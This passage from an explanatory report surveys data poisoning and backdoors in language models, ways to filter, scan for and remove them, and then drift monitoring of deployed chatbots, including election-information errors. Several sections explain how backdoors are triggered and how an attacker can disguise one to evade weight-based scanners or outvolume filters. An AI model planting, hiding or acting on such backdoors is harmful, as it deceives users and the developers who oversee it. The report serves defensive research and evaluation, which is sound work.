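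The same model did reproduce other propaganda. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl stored it at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence, it continued the article almost word for word. A released model had evidently memorized the text, but this doesn't show that it would assert the article's claims to a user who asks about Ukraine. There is also no sign that RT wrote the article for AI models rather than human readers.

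*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that state media in training data affects what released models say. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises its six studies. Text scripted by China's Publicity Department appears frequently in public training datasets, and commercial models can reproduce distinctive phrases from it. GPT-3.5 answered questions about China much more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models portrayed governments with tighter control of the media more favourably in the local language.

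The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and such countries may also have less online criticism of the government for models to learn from. The researchers suspect that the effect is a by-product of ordinary training and not an attempt to manipulate AI, in which case it isn't data poisoning. Still, the effect suggests that someone could deliberately shift a model's answers by publishing enough text in a language with few competing sources.

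### Protest campaigns against AI training

Some people openly try to spoil training data because they object to companies using their work. The best-known early tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It alters pictures in ways that people barely notice, so that an image generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw cats when asked for dogs. Its results don't carry over directly to chatbots, which learn mainly from text.

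The campaigns of 2026 feed text to crawlers through tools such as Poison Fountain and Nepenthes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced a single Nepenthes page into a public training dataset, but that is far from evidence of an effect on a released model.

These campaigns would probably need far more text than the few hundred documents that were enough to create a backdoor in laboratory experiments, because random errors on many subjects don't reinforce one another.

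### Whether anyone has poisoned a leading model

None of these is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a leading model's pretraining. The RT article is good evidence that a piece of propaganda entered a model's training data, while the Pravda network and the protest campaigns are mainly evidence that people intended to influence models.

Incident databases need careful reading on this subject. The AI Incident Database lists the Pravda network as "allegedly" seeding AI models, but NewsGuard's audit, one of the reports filed there, is largely about pages that chatbots retrieved. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, says that over 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft counted 31 companies and over 50 prompts.

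A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Few outsiders can check the training data, a developer that finds poison may prefer not to announce it, and a planted false belief looks like any other mistake. Suppose that a successful attack had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The absence of a report would then shift the odds in favour of "no attack" by a factor of only

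$$\frac{1}{1-0.1} \approx 1.1.$$

If a crude attack made a chatbot repeat the same false claim to everyone, users and auditors would have many chances to notice it, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that no such attack has happened.

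## Preventing and detecting poisoned data

Developers can try to keep planted text out of a training set, look for its effects in the finished model, or limit what a poisoned model can do. No single control covers every kind of poisoning. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models that researchers poisoned themselves, so it is a poor guide to how well the controls would work against a real attacker.

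### Choosing sources and keeping records

The first control is to choose sources carefully and record where each item came from. The NSA recommends a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. If a developer learns that someone took over a website in March, the log shows which documents came from that site afterwards. The developer can then leave them out of the next training run, although this does not change a model already trained on them. Someone has to discover the takeover first, because the log does not detect it.

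Using only trusted sources reduces the risk, but a developer like the Olmo 3 team would lose most of its pretraining text without web pages. The NSA nevertheless advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital training a small model could follow that advice, but it is hardly practical for the developer of a general chatbot.

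For web data, the NSA suggests looking for agreement between sites, for example by trusting an image's caption only if many sites give the same one. That would stop an attacker who had bought one expired domain, but it would work badly against the Pravda network, whose many sites carry the same material.

### What a hash or signature proves

A file's cryptographic hash changes if even one character in the file changes, and making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

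Hashes and signatures don't show whether a file was already poisoned when it was hashed or signed. Suppose that a contractor writes 1,000 example answers, slips a backdoor into 50 of them and signs the file. Every later check of the signature will succeed, because the file is the one the contractor signed. Similarly, if a publisher hashes a copy of Wikipedia that already contains a malicious edit, the copy will still match its hash.

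Signatures still help developers detect changes an employee makes to the file after it is signed, and identify whose work to investigate if the backdoor is discovered. NSA recommends that people sign each revision they make and that developers abort a training run if the database fails its check.

### Filtering a billion documents

Filters look at the content itself, but poisoned documents are so rare that even a very accurate filter mostly flags clean ones. Suppose that a collection of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

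$$250 \times 0.99 \approx 248 \text{ poisoned documents flagged}$$

$$999{,}999{,}750 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ clean documents flagged}$$

Only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned, and reviewing all the flagged documents at ten seconds each would take about 14 years of full-time work. Counting the flags wouldn't reveal the attack either. A clean collection would also produce about ten million flags, and that number would vary by some 3,000 either way by chance, far more than the 248 the attack adds.

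A developer who deletes everything flagged is in a better position. Losing 1% of the clean documents is a small loss compared with the roughly 85% of collected data that the Olmo 3 team's first filters removed. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments even 100 weren't enough to make a model produce gibberish. This imaginary filter would probably defeat that attack, even though nearly everything it deleted was harmless.

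The attacker can respond by planting 25,000 documents, so that about 250 get through. Hu and colleagues argue that filters must therefore catch almost all the poison (near-perfect recall). Whether they need to depends on how much the attacker can plant. If the attacker can't get more than 250 documents into the collection, a filter that catches 60% of them would leave at most 100.

The assumed 99% is the weakest part of the example. Random characters are easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, and one of their triggers was an everyday file path. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data, so a filter that searches the data for suspicious triggers would find nothing.

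Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies, stops an attacker from poisoning a dataset by posting one page thousands of times. It is less effective against varied text. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from 10,000 topics and 50 writing styles, enough for 500,000 combinations.

### Two pieces of advice from 2025

The NSA's guidance from May 2025 suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. According to the guidance, this works if there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues tested that case later that year and found that 100 times more clean data barely raised the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

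The advice to add more data makes more sense for false claims, which extra text on the subject may contradict, than for backdoors, because the extra text won't contain the rare trigger. The guidance's suggestion to create slight variations of existing examples has the same weakness. Extra data from the open web may also bring in more poison.

The guidance's rule of thumb is that attacks cause abrupt change and drift causes gradual change, but this fails for a backdoor that causes neither. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, and a backdoor makes every answer wrong when the question contains its trigger. If the trigger appears in one question in 100,000, accuracy falls from 90% to 89.9991%, which is too small a drop for anyone monitoring the average to notice.

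Experiments support this. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For each type of attack, the models' average scores on four general tests were within roughly 2.5 percentage points of those of models given the same fine-tuning without the poison. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 points in some cases. Such a difference could be a useful warning, but only to someone who has an otherwise identical, unpoisoned model for comparison.

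Watching for abrupt changes is still sensible because it can reveal a crude attack or a broken data feed. But an operator would be wrong to take steady performance as evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

The most practical scanner of 2026 comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner makes use of this in three steps:

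1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these often reproduce poisoned examples.
2. It picks out strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It tries pieces of those strings as triggers and ranks them by their effect. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

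The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Someone using the scanner needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to backdoors from poisoned pretraining data.

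According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Someone scanning thousands of public models, nearly all of them presumably clean, would need a much more precise estimate.

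Backdoors without a fixed output are harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports mixed results on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

A trigger can also be a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The full scanner might do somewhat better.

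Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as making a model answer harmful requests, but not the trigger. Their best method inserted about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

That result flatters the method, because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list and knew where in the prompt to put it. A defender could try every single token in a model's vocabulary, but phrases are another matter. With 24,000 tokens to choose from, the number of three-token phrases is

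$$24{,}000^3 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{13}.$$

Three other methods, which build a trigger step by step instead of choosing from a list, never found the real one. They found jailbreaks, strings that break down a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the real trigger's top ranking meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious anyway, and a buyer would have good reason to reject it without knowing the cause.

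*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a defender must know the attacker's aim to detect a backdoor. A normal model also changes its behaviour when a prompt begins with an instruction to answer in Spanish, so a search for every such change would raise many false alarms. Microsoft's results show that a scanner can sometimes work without knowing the aim, at least when the backdoor's output is fixed. The post's argument is more convincing for a backdoor that makes a model slightly hostile to one politician, since ordinary models have slants too.

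An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running it. On two small models, the method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker hid the changes so that they did not show in the parts of the model that the method examines, the method failed in all 16 cases. The attacker used random noise as the disguise in eight of these models, and the backdoor still worked every time.

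Nobody seems to have had the chance to test a scanner on a real attacker's backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no public confirmation, in the sources it reviewed, of a learned backdoor in any released model. The detection rates therefore come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, often with triggers chosen for convenience.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

More training on clean data is the simplest remedy, but it worked only slowly in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), 20 clean updates had no effect on the backdoors in the models.

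They had more success by removing a backdoor they knew about. They trained six models, each with up to eight backdoors, to ignore one trigger at a time, and this often weakened other backdoors too. For instance, in one Llama model, unlearning a switch to German also suppressed a switch to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly kept success rates near 100% unless the training targeted that type.

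Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, so the two methods could complement each other. But Bouger and colleagues planted most of the backdoors themselves, all with triggers of three unusual words. An attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the one that a developer removes.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same aim as the suspected one, then trains the model to behave properly when the dummy trigger appears. In their main experiments, they used 200 examples to plant the dummy and another 200 to remove it. They report that the unknown backdoor then succeeded much less often in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with little loss of usefulness.

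The procedure probably works because backdoors with the same aim change a model's internal activity in similar ways. On a scale where 1 means the changes are in exactly the same direction, similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's aim correctly, because a dummy backdoor for harmful answers may do nothing about one that inserts security flaws into code.

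Removing parts of the model is less promising. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that relate different parts of a text to each other. This lowered the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made answers hostile, removing 90% of components raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81% and reduced the knowledge score to the level of guessing.

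Finding where a model recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily help to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that detected triggers almost perfectly, but some of them did not control what the model did next. Retraining can even make backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this happened in the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024, when models were trained on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

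### Limiting what an agent can do

The last control assumes that a backdoor may have got through everything else. An agent that runs a malicious command does damage only if the surrounding software lets it. Hu and colleagues recommend several limits:

- running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer
- giving it only the permissions that its task requires
- allowing risky actions only if they are on an approved list or a person confirms them
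- screening commands with separate software before they run

These limits work even if nobody finds the trigger. If the sandbox blocks all but a few approved websites, an agent can't download a program from an attacker's site, whatever prompted it to try. These limits also protect against mistakes and against instructions hidden in web pages.

Hu and colleagues argue for these limits but didn't test them against their own backdoor. Human confirmation may be the weakest limit, because a tired user could approve a download while setting up a system. None of the limits helps much when the harm lies in the text, such as slanted medical advice. They also wouldn't catch a flaw in code that the agent was supposed to write, unless somebody reviewed the code.

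### What a buyer can ask for

Most buyers never see the training data. The certificate NSA advises them to ask for covers only "known" compromised material, so a supplier that has never looked for any can truthfully sign it. The guidance also says suppliers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. This evidence is more useful than the certificate because buyers can examine it.

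| Request | What a good answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The main data sources, with dates and shares | How much of the text outsiders could have written | Whether any of it was malicious |
| A filter test with planted documents | How much poison the filter caught and how much clean data it removed | Poison unlike the test documents |
| A training test with harmless backdoors | Which ones survived post-training | Backdoors with other aims |
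| Scan results for the exact version on sale, with the scanner's error rates | No sign of the backdoors the scanner can find | Subtle backdoors, and attackers who know the scanner |
| A signature on the weights, or a fixed version number for a hosted model | That the supplier tested the version it is selling | Whether that version was clean |
| A promise to report any tampering found later | That the buyer will hear about known problems | Tampering that nobody finds |

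A supplier can easily provide the list of sources, the version number and the promise to report tampering, so a refusal ought to worry a buyer. The training test, an idea from the 2024 pretraining experiments, is more demanding. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model couldn't run it on the original pretraining, but it could pass the buyer's question on to the original developer.

A buyer who downloads the weights can also run a scanner or hire someone to do it, but a buyer using a hosted model can only send prompts and study the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, so that it may drift towards its poisoned training text. In tests on several open models, this set off hidden backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts. Failing to find a backdoor this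 way would be weak evidence of safety, since a poisoned model might never drift towards that text.

Buyers can set an agent's permissions without relying on a supplier's assurances. A company that lets an agent read its documents but not delete them or send them elsewhere limits the damage a backdoor could do, even if it never learns whether the model has one.

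## Measuring drift in what a deployed model is asked

A deployed model can become less accurate even if nobody attacks it or changes its weights. Users may start asking about subjects it handles badly, or the right answers may change after its training ends. The provider may also have changed the model, which can look the same from outside. These problems need different remedies, and no single measurement detects all of them.

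### Three kinds of drift

Here, $x$ is an input, such as a user's question, and $y$ is the right output. $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, $P(y)$ is how often each output is the right one, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an output is right for a given input. The subscript $0$ marks the launch, and the subscript $t$ marks a later date.

| Kind of drift | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
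| Input drift (covariate shift) | $P_t(x) \neq P_0(x)$ | More users ask about elections |
| Outcome drift (label shift) | $P_t(y) \neq P_0(y)$ | Fewer of the emails that a model sorts are urgent |
| Answer drift (concept drift) | $P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_0(y \mid x)$ | A new law changes who may witness a ballot |

Input drift can be fast. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, put elections and voting at 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in a recent week. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at more than 5% on Election Day, 3 November.

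Outcome drift matters most when a model classifies inputs. Suppose a model flags 90% of urgent emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10% of all emails are urgent, about 67% of its flags are correct. If the urgent share falls to 1%, only about 15% are correct, even though the model's error rates for urgent and other emails haven't changed.

Minnesota's rule on who can witness an absentee ballot is an example of answer drift. The witness used to have to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since a 2024 change in the law, any adult US citizen can do it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that chatbots often still gave the old rule.

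The three kinds overlap, because

$$P(y) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x).$$

The frequency of outcomes can therefore change only if the inputs or the right answers to them change. In the email example, urgent messages became rarer because people sent different emails.

### How accuracy falls when no topic gets worse

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers questions about accounts, deliveries and refunds. Its accuracy on each topic stays the same, but customers start asking more about refunds, the topic it is least accurate on.

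| Topic | Accuracy | Share at launch | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| Deliveries | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Refunds | 70% | 20% | 40% |

Overall accuracy is the average for the three topics, weighted by their shares:

$$0.5 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 70 = 88.5\%$$

$$0.3 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 70 = 83.5\%$$

Wrong answers rise from 115 to 165 in every 1,000, an increase of 43%, although the model hasn't changed.

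A common measure of such a change is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether current loan applicants resemble the people their scoring model was built on. If $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ at launch and $q_i$ its share later, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

For the shop's assistant, this gives

$$(-0.2)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + 0 + (0.2)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24.$$

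The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. These cutoffs have no fixed relation to accuracy. If the assistant were 90% accurate on every topic, its overall accuracy would stay at 90%, even though the index would still be 0.24.

The index can't detect answer drift, because the formula contains only the shares. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a new law makes many refund answers wrong, so accuracy on refunds drops from 70% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls to 82.5%, which is worse than in the first example, but the index is zero.

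The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the inputs. If elections are one category and everything else is another, the change in Claude's conversations gives an index of about 0.10. If the first category is instead politics in the broad sense, which rose from 5.75% to about 10%, the index is about 0.03 and barely reflects the tenfold rise in election questions.

The index also becomes infinite when users ask about a topic that nobody asked about at launch, because that topic's $p_i$ is zero. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small number or putting rare topics in an "other" category. With ten categories and only 100 queries from each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

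### What happened to older predictive models

The best-known case of drift disrupting a working system involves a model that many US hospitals used to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. The model came from Epic, a maker of medical records software. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused false alerts.

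Wong and colleagues counted a sepsis model's alerts at 24 hospitals for a 2021 paper in *JAMA Network Open*. Daily alerts rose by 43% at the start of the pandemic even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. These counts measure the extra work the model caused, but not how many alerts were wrong or whether any patient came to harm. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis.

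Models can also become less accurate gradually. Davis and colleagues (2017) built models to predict kidney injury using one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but the risks they predicted became too high, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

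Vela and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets from health care, finance, transport and weather, and found that quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models were stable for long periods and then failed abruptly. Because the researchers chose which combinations to test, the 91% figure doesn't estimate the share of models in use that are failing.

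A change in the mix of topics can change the overall accuracy of any system that handles some topics better than others, including a language model. One that read hospital notes to predict sepsis would have faced the same change in patients in 2020. The rates apply much less well to chatbots. A chatbot has learned from far more varied text than a sepsis model and can look up current information, so an unusual mix of questions may do it less damage. But its operator may never learn whether an answer was right, whereas a hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis.

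### How a model's knowledge goes out of date

Researchers test for outdated knowledge with questions whose right answers depend on the date, such as who holds a certain office. FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues published in 2023, sorts 600 questions by how fast their answers change. On questions with fast-changing answers, the models of the time did poorly without search results and much better when the researchers put search results in the prompt.

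A good test of this kind keeps the old answers as well as the current one, so that it can separate out-of-date answers, such as the previous office-holder, from other mistakes, such as someone who never held the office. If the test records only "right" or "wrong", nobody can tell these apart afterwards.

A developer's announced cutoff date isn't a reliable guide to what a model knows. Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's knowledge of a source often matched a version of that source from before the announced date. One reason was that new web crawls contain a good deal of old text.

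*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how to keep a model current. The researchers divided Common Crawl's archive into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models with up to 3 billion weights on each month in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart.

Models trained only on each new month's pages stayed current but forgot older material. On pages from earlier months, their perplexity (higher means worse prediction) was about 9% above that of a model trained on all months together. The researchers then filled half of each update with pages from earlier months and lowered the learning rate over the years, which almost eliminated the forgetting. On general web pages, the updated models nearly matched or beat the retrained series while using 2.6 times less computing.

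How fast a model aged depended on the subject. These figures compare models that learned only from each new month with the model trained on everything up to July 2024. They cover text from all the months that a model had not yet reached, in some cases more than ten years ahead:

| Text | How much higher perplexity was on later months |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016 | 19% |
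| General web pages | 16% |
| News sites | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 6% |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | 1% |

The best remedy varied too. Repeating old pages helped with mathematics and with NumPy, an older programming library, but made models worse at PyTorch, because many of the repeated pages predated PyTorch. So a single update schedule will suit some of a chatbot's users better than others.

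Perplexity is an indirect measure of what users care about. A model can assign a low probability to the text of a new page because of its layout or style, and still answer questions about its subject correctly. Li and colleagues tried to measure accuracy instead, but at this scale they couldn't separate real differences from noise. Their results show that models become outdated faster on some subjects than on others, but not how many more wrong answers a user would get each year.

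### What search repairs

Models can give outdated answers even when they can search the web for facts newer than their training data. In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models questions about voting in ten US states, with web search switched on, and checked the answers against official sources. Of 900 answers in English, 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate in some other way, and 16% were incomplete or unclear.

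One reason is that a model may not search when it should. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched in those cases, though the questions may also have differed in other ways.

Search can also return an outdated page. In Arizona, voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the previous deadline of five business days in at least some answers. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the correct deadline was Sunday the 8th, and a voter who relied on the old rule could have turned up on Tuesday the 10th, two days late.

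Comparing models can help show whether errors come from the available information or from the models themselves. In Arizona, accuracy differed by only 23 percentage points between the best and worst models, and none scored above 70%. The researchers infer that current information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was probably available and some models used it badly. Election officials can help make current information easier to find by taking down or labelling old pages, but only developers can fix how models use it.

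The researchers chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, so these rates are not national averages. They asked each question only once per model and language. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have.

### Why the October voting test can't isolate outdated answers

The most widely reported test of 2026 used a broader category. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, describes a study the nonprofit commissioned before the midterms, which tested seven chatbots and search tools. The questions copied popular Google autocomplete searches word for word, so they sample real inputs better than questions a researcher invents.

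In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact", and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it had found comparable results on the web version.

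The 13.9% figure can't measure drift, because it combines outdated facts with every other factual error. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's article, reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This error would count the same toward the figure whether the dates came from a previous election, came from another state or were made up by the model.

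De la Fuente and colleagues found equal shares of outdated and otherwise inaccurate answers. This doesn't establish that half of the 13.9% was outdated, because they tested different models on different questions, in states with unusually many recent changes.

A better test would compare chatbots' answers about rules that changed after the models' training with their answers about similar rules that didn't. Suppose chatbots got 20% of the changed rules wrong and 8% of the unchanged ones. The 12-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the changes. If both rates were 14%, outdated knowledge would probably not be the main cause of the errors. The test would also have to record which rule the chatbot gave, and a second run with search switched off would help to trace where the outdated answers came from.

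### A procedure for monitoring

An operator can combine several measurements so that each covers some of what the others miss:

1. **Keep a fixed test set.** Ask the same questions at regular intervals, with the same settings. Someone has to recheck the answer key against current sources and note every change. Otherwise a model that repeats a repealed rule will keep getting full marks.
2. **Grade fresh samples.** Draw recent questions at random from each topic and have people check the answers against current sources.
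3. **Track the inputs.** Record the share of each topic and language, the length of questions, and the share that fits no existing topic. The population stability index belongs here.
4. **Set thresholds in advance.** A wrong drug dose justifies a much lower threshold than a wrong opening time.
5. **Decide who responds and how.** Somebody needs the authority to correct a document, send a topic to human staff or switch the system off.

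NSA and its partners likewise recommend monitoring both inputs and outputs, and let the operator decide how often. Kore and colleagues (2024), whose study the guidance cites, tested such monitoring on medical images, including chest X-rays from the start of the pandemic. They found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs. Whether a method detected the change depended heavily on the number of images.

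Sample size is also a problem for graded answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88.5% to 83.5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an operator needs about 750 graded answers from each period. Someone who grades 50 a month will miss most falls of that size. Checking often creates the opposite problem. With a 5% risk of a false alarm every week, the chance of at least one in a year is

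$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

A sensible response to a single alarm is therefore to grade a second, larger sample before changing anything expensive.

If the operator has accuracy figures for each topic, it can work out how much of a fall came from the mix of questions. With $a_i$ for accuracy on topic $i$ at launch and $b_i$ for accuracy later, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\sum_i q_i b_i - \sum_i p_i a_i = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,a_i + \sum_i q_i\,(b_i - a_i).$$

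The first sum on the right is the effect of the changed mix of topics, and the second is the effect of changed accuracy within topics. For the shop's assistant, the changed mix accounts for the entire 5-point fall. If accuracy on refunds had also dropped from 70% to 60%, overall accuracy would have fallen another 4 points, which would appear in the second sum.

| What the operator sees | Likely explanation | First response |
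|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the fixed questions, although the right answers are the same | The model, its settings or its sources changed | Ask the provider, or go back to an earlier version |
| New topic shares, with steady accuracy on each topic | Input drift | Improve the weak topic or send it to human staff |
| Errors mainly on questions whose right answer changed | Answer drift | Correct the documents the model reads, and stop answering until they are right |
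| Lower accuracy on a topic, with no change in its share or its rules | Harder questions within the topic | Read a sample and divide the topic |

Retraining isn't the first response in any of these cases, because it can take months and most operators don't control the model's training. An operator that controls the document store can correct a refund policy there the same day.

### Where monitoring fails for open-ended text

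The procedure works best when each question belongs to one topic and has one right answer, which is less often true of conversations. A request for a registration deadline and a request for help deciding which judge to vote for both count as "elections", but a model can handle one well and the other badly. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. If users move from asking about deadlines to asking how to vote, the topic's share of conversations stays the same.

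The questions in a fixed test set also tend to cover one fact at a time. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A test made up of direct questions would have given a much too favourable picture.

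Graders who look only for false statements can easily miss omissions. CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in three states in 2026 in which two models' error rates had dropped to zero. But when the testers asked ChatGPT for the candidates in current primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time.

A language model that grades a chatbot's answers may accept outdated ones if its own knowledge ends at about the same time as the chatbot's. De la Fuente and colleagues reduced this risk by first compiling current answers from official sources. A model compared each response with these answers, and seven analysts then did the grading. This method is practical for 150 questions, but not for everything people ask a general chatbot.

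Complaints can't be relied on to reveal these errors, because a voter who receives a plausible but wrong deadline has no reason to complain until it is too late, and may not connect the problem with the chatbot even then. Users who lose confidence may also stop asking about a topic the chatbot often gets wrong, which would raise the overall accuracy rate.

### What health regulators ask of devices in use

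Medical devices have the most developed rules on this, though most of those rules were not written with drift in mind. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. A slow loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

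The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with updates more directly. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to an AI device and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to retrain a model that has drifted, but the manufacturer still has to notice the drift. Draft guidance from January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor performance in use, but did not require a particular measure of drift.

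The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. These reports could reveal a gradual decline in a model's performance, but only if hospitals recognise the model's mistakes and tell the manufacturer.

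The AI Act will require high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. For AI in medical devices, this requirement applies from August 2028. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". They mention a new X-ray machine as a typical cause of drift, because it can change the appearance of the images a model receives. The Act doesn't specify how much accuracy a model may lose after such a change and still count as performing consistently.

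## Checking for changes in the model and for training on AI-written text

A chatbot's answers can change even if users keep asking the same questions and the right answers stay the same. One cause is that the provider has updated the model without changing its name. A slower cause is that text written by AI models ends up in the training data of later models. People often call both "drift", but they need different checks.

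### What the prime-number test measured

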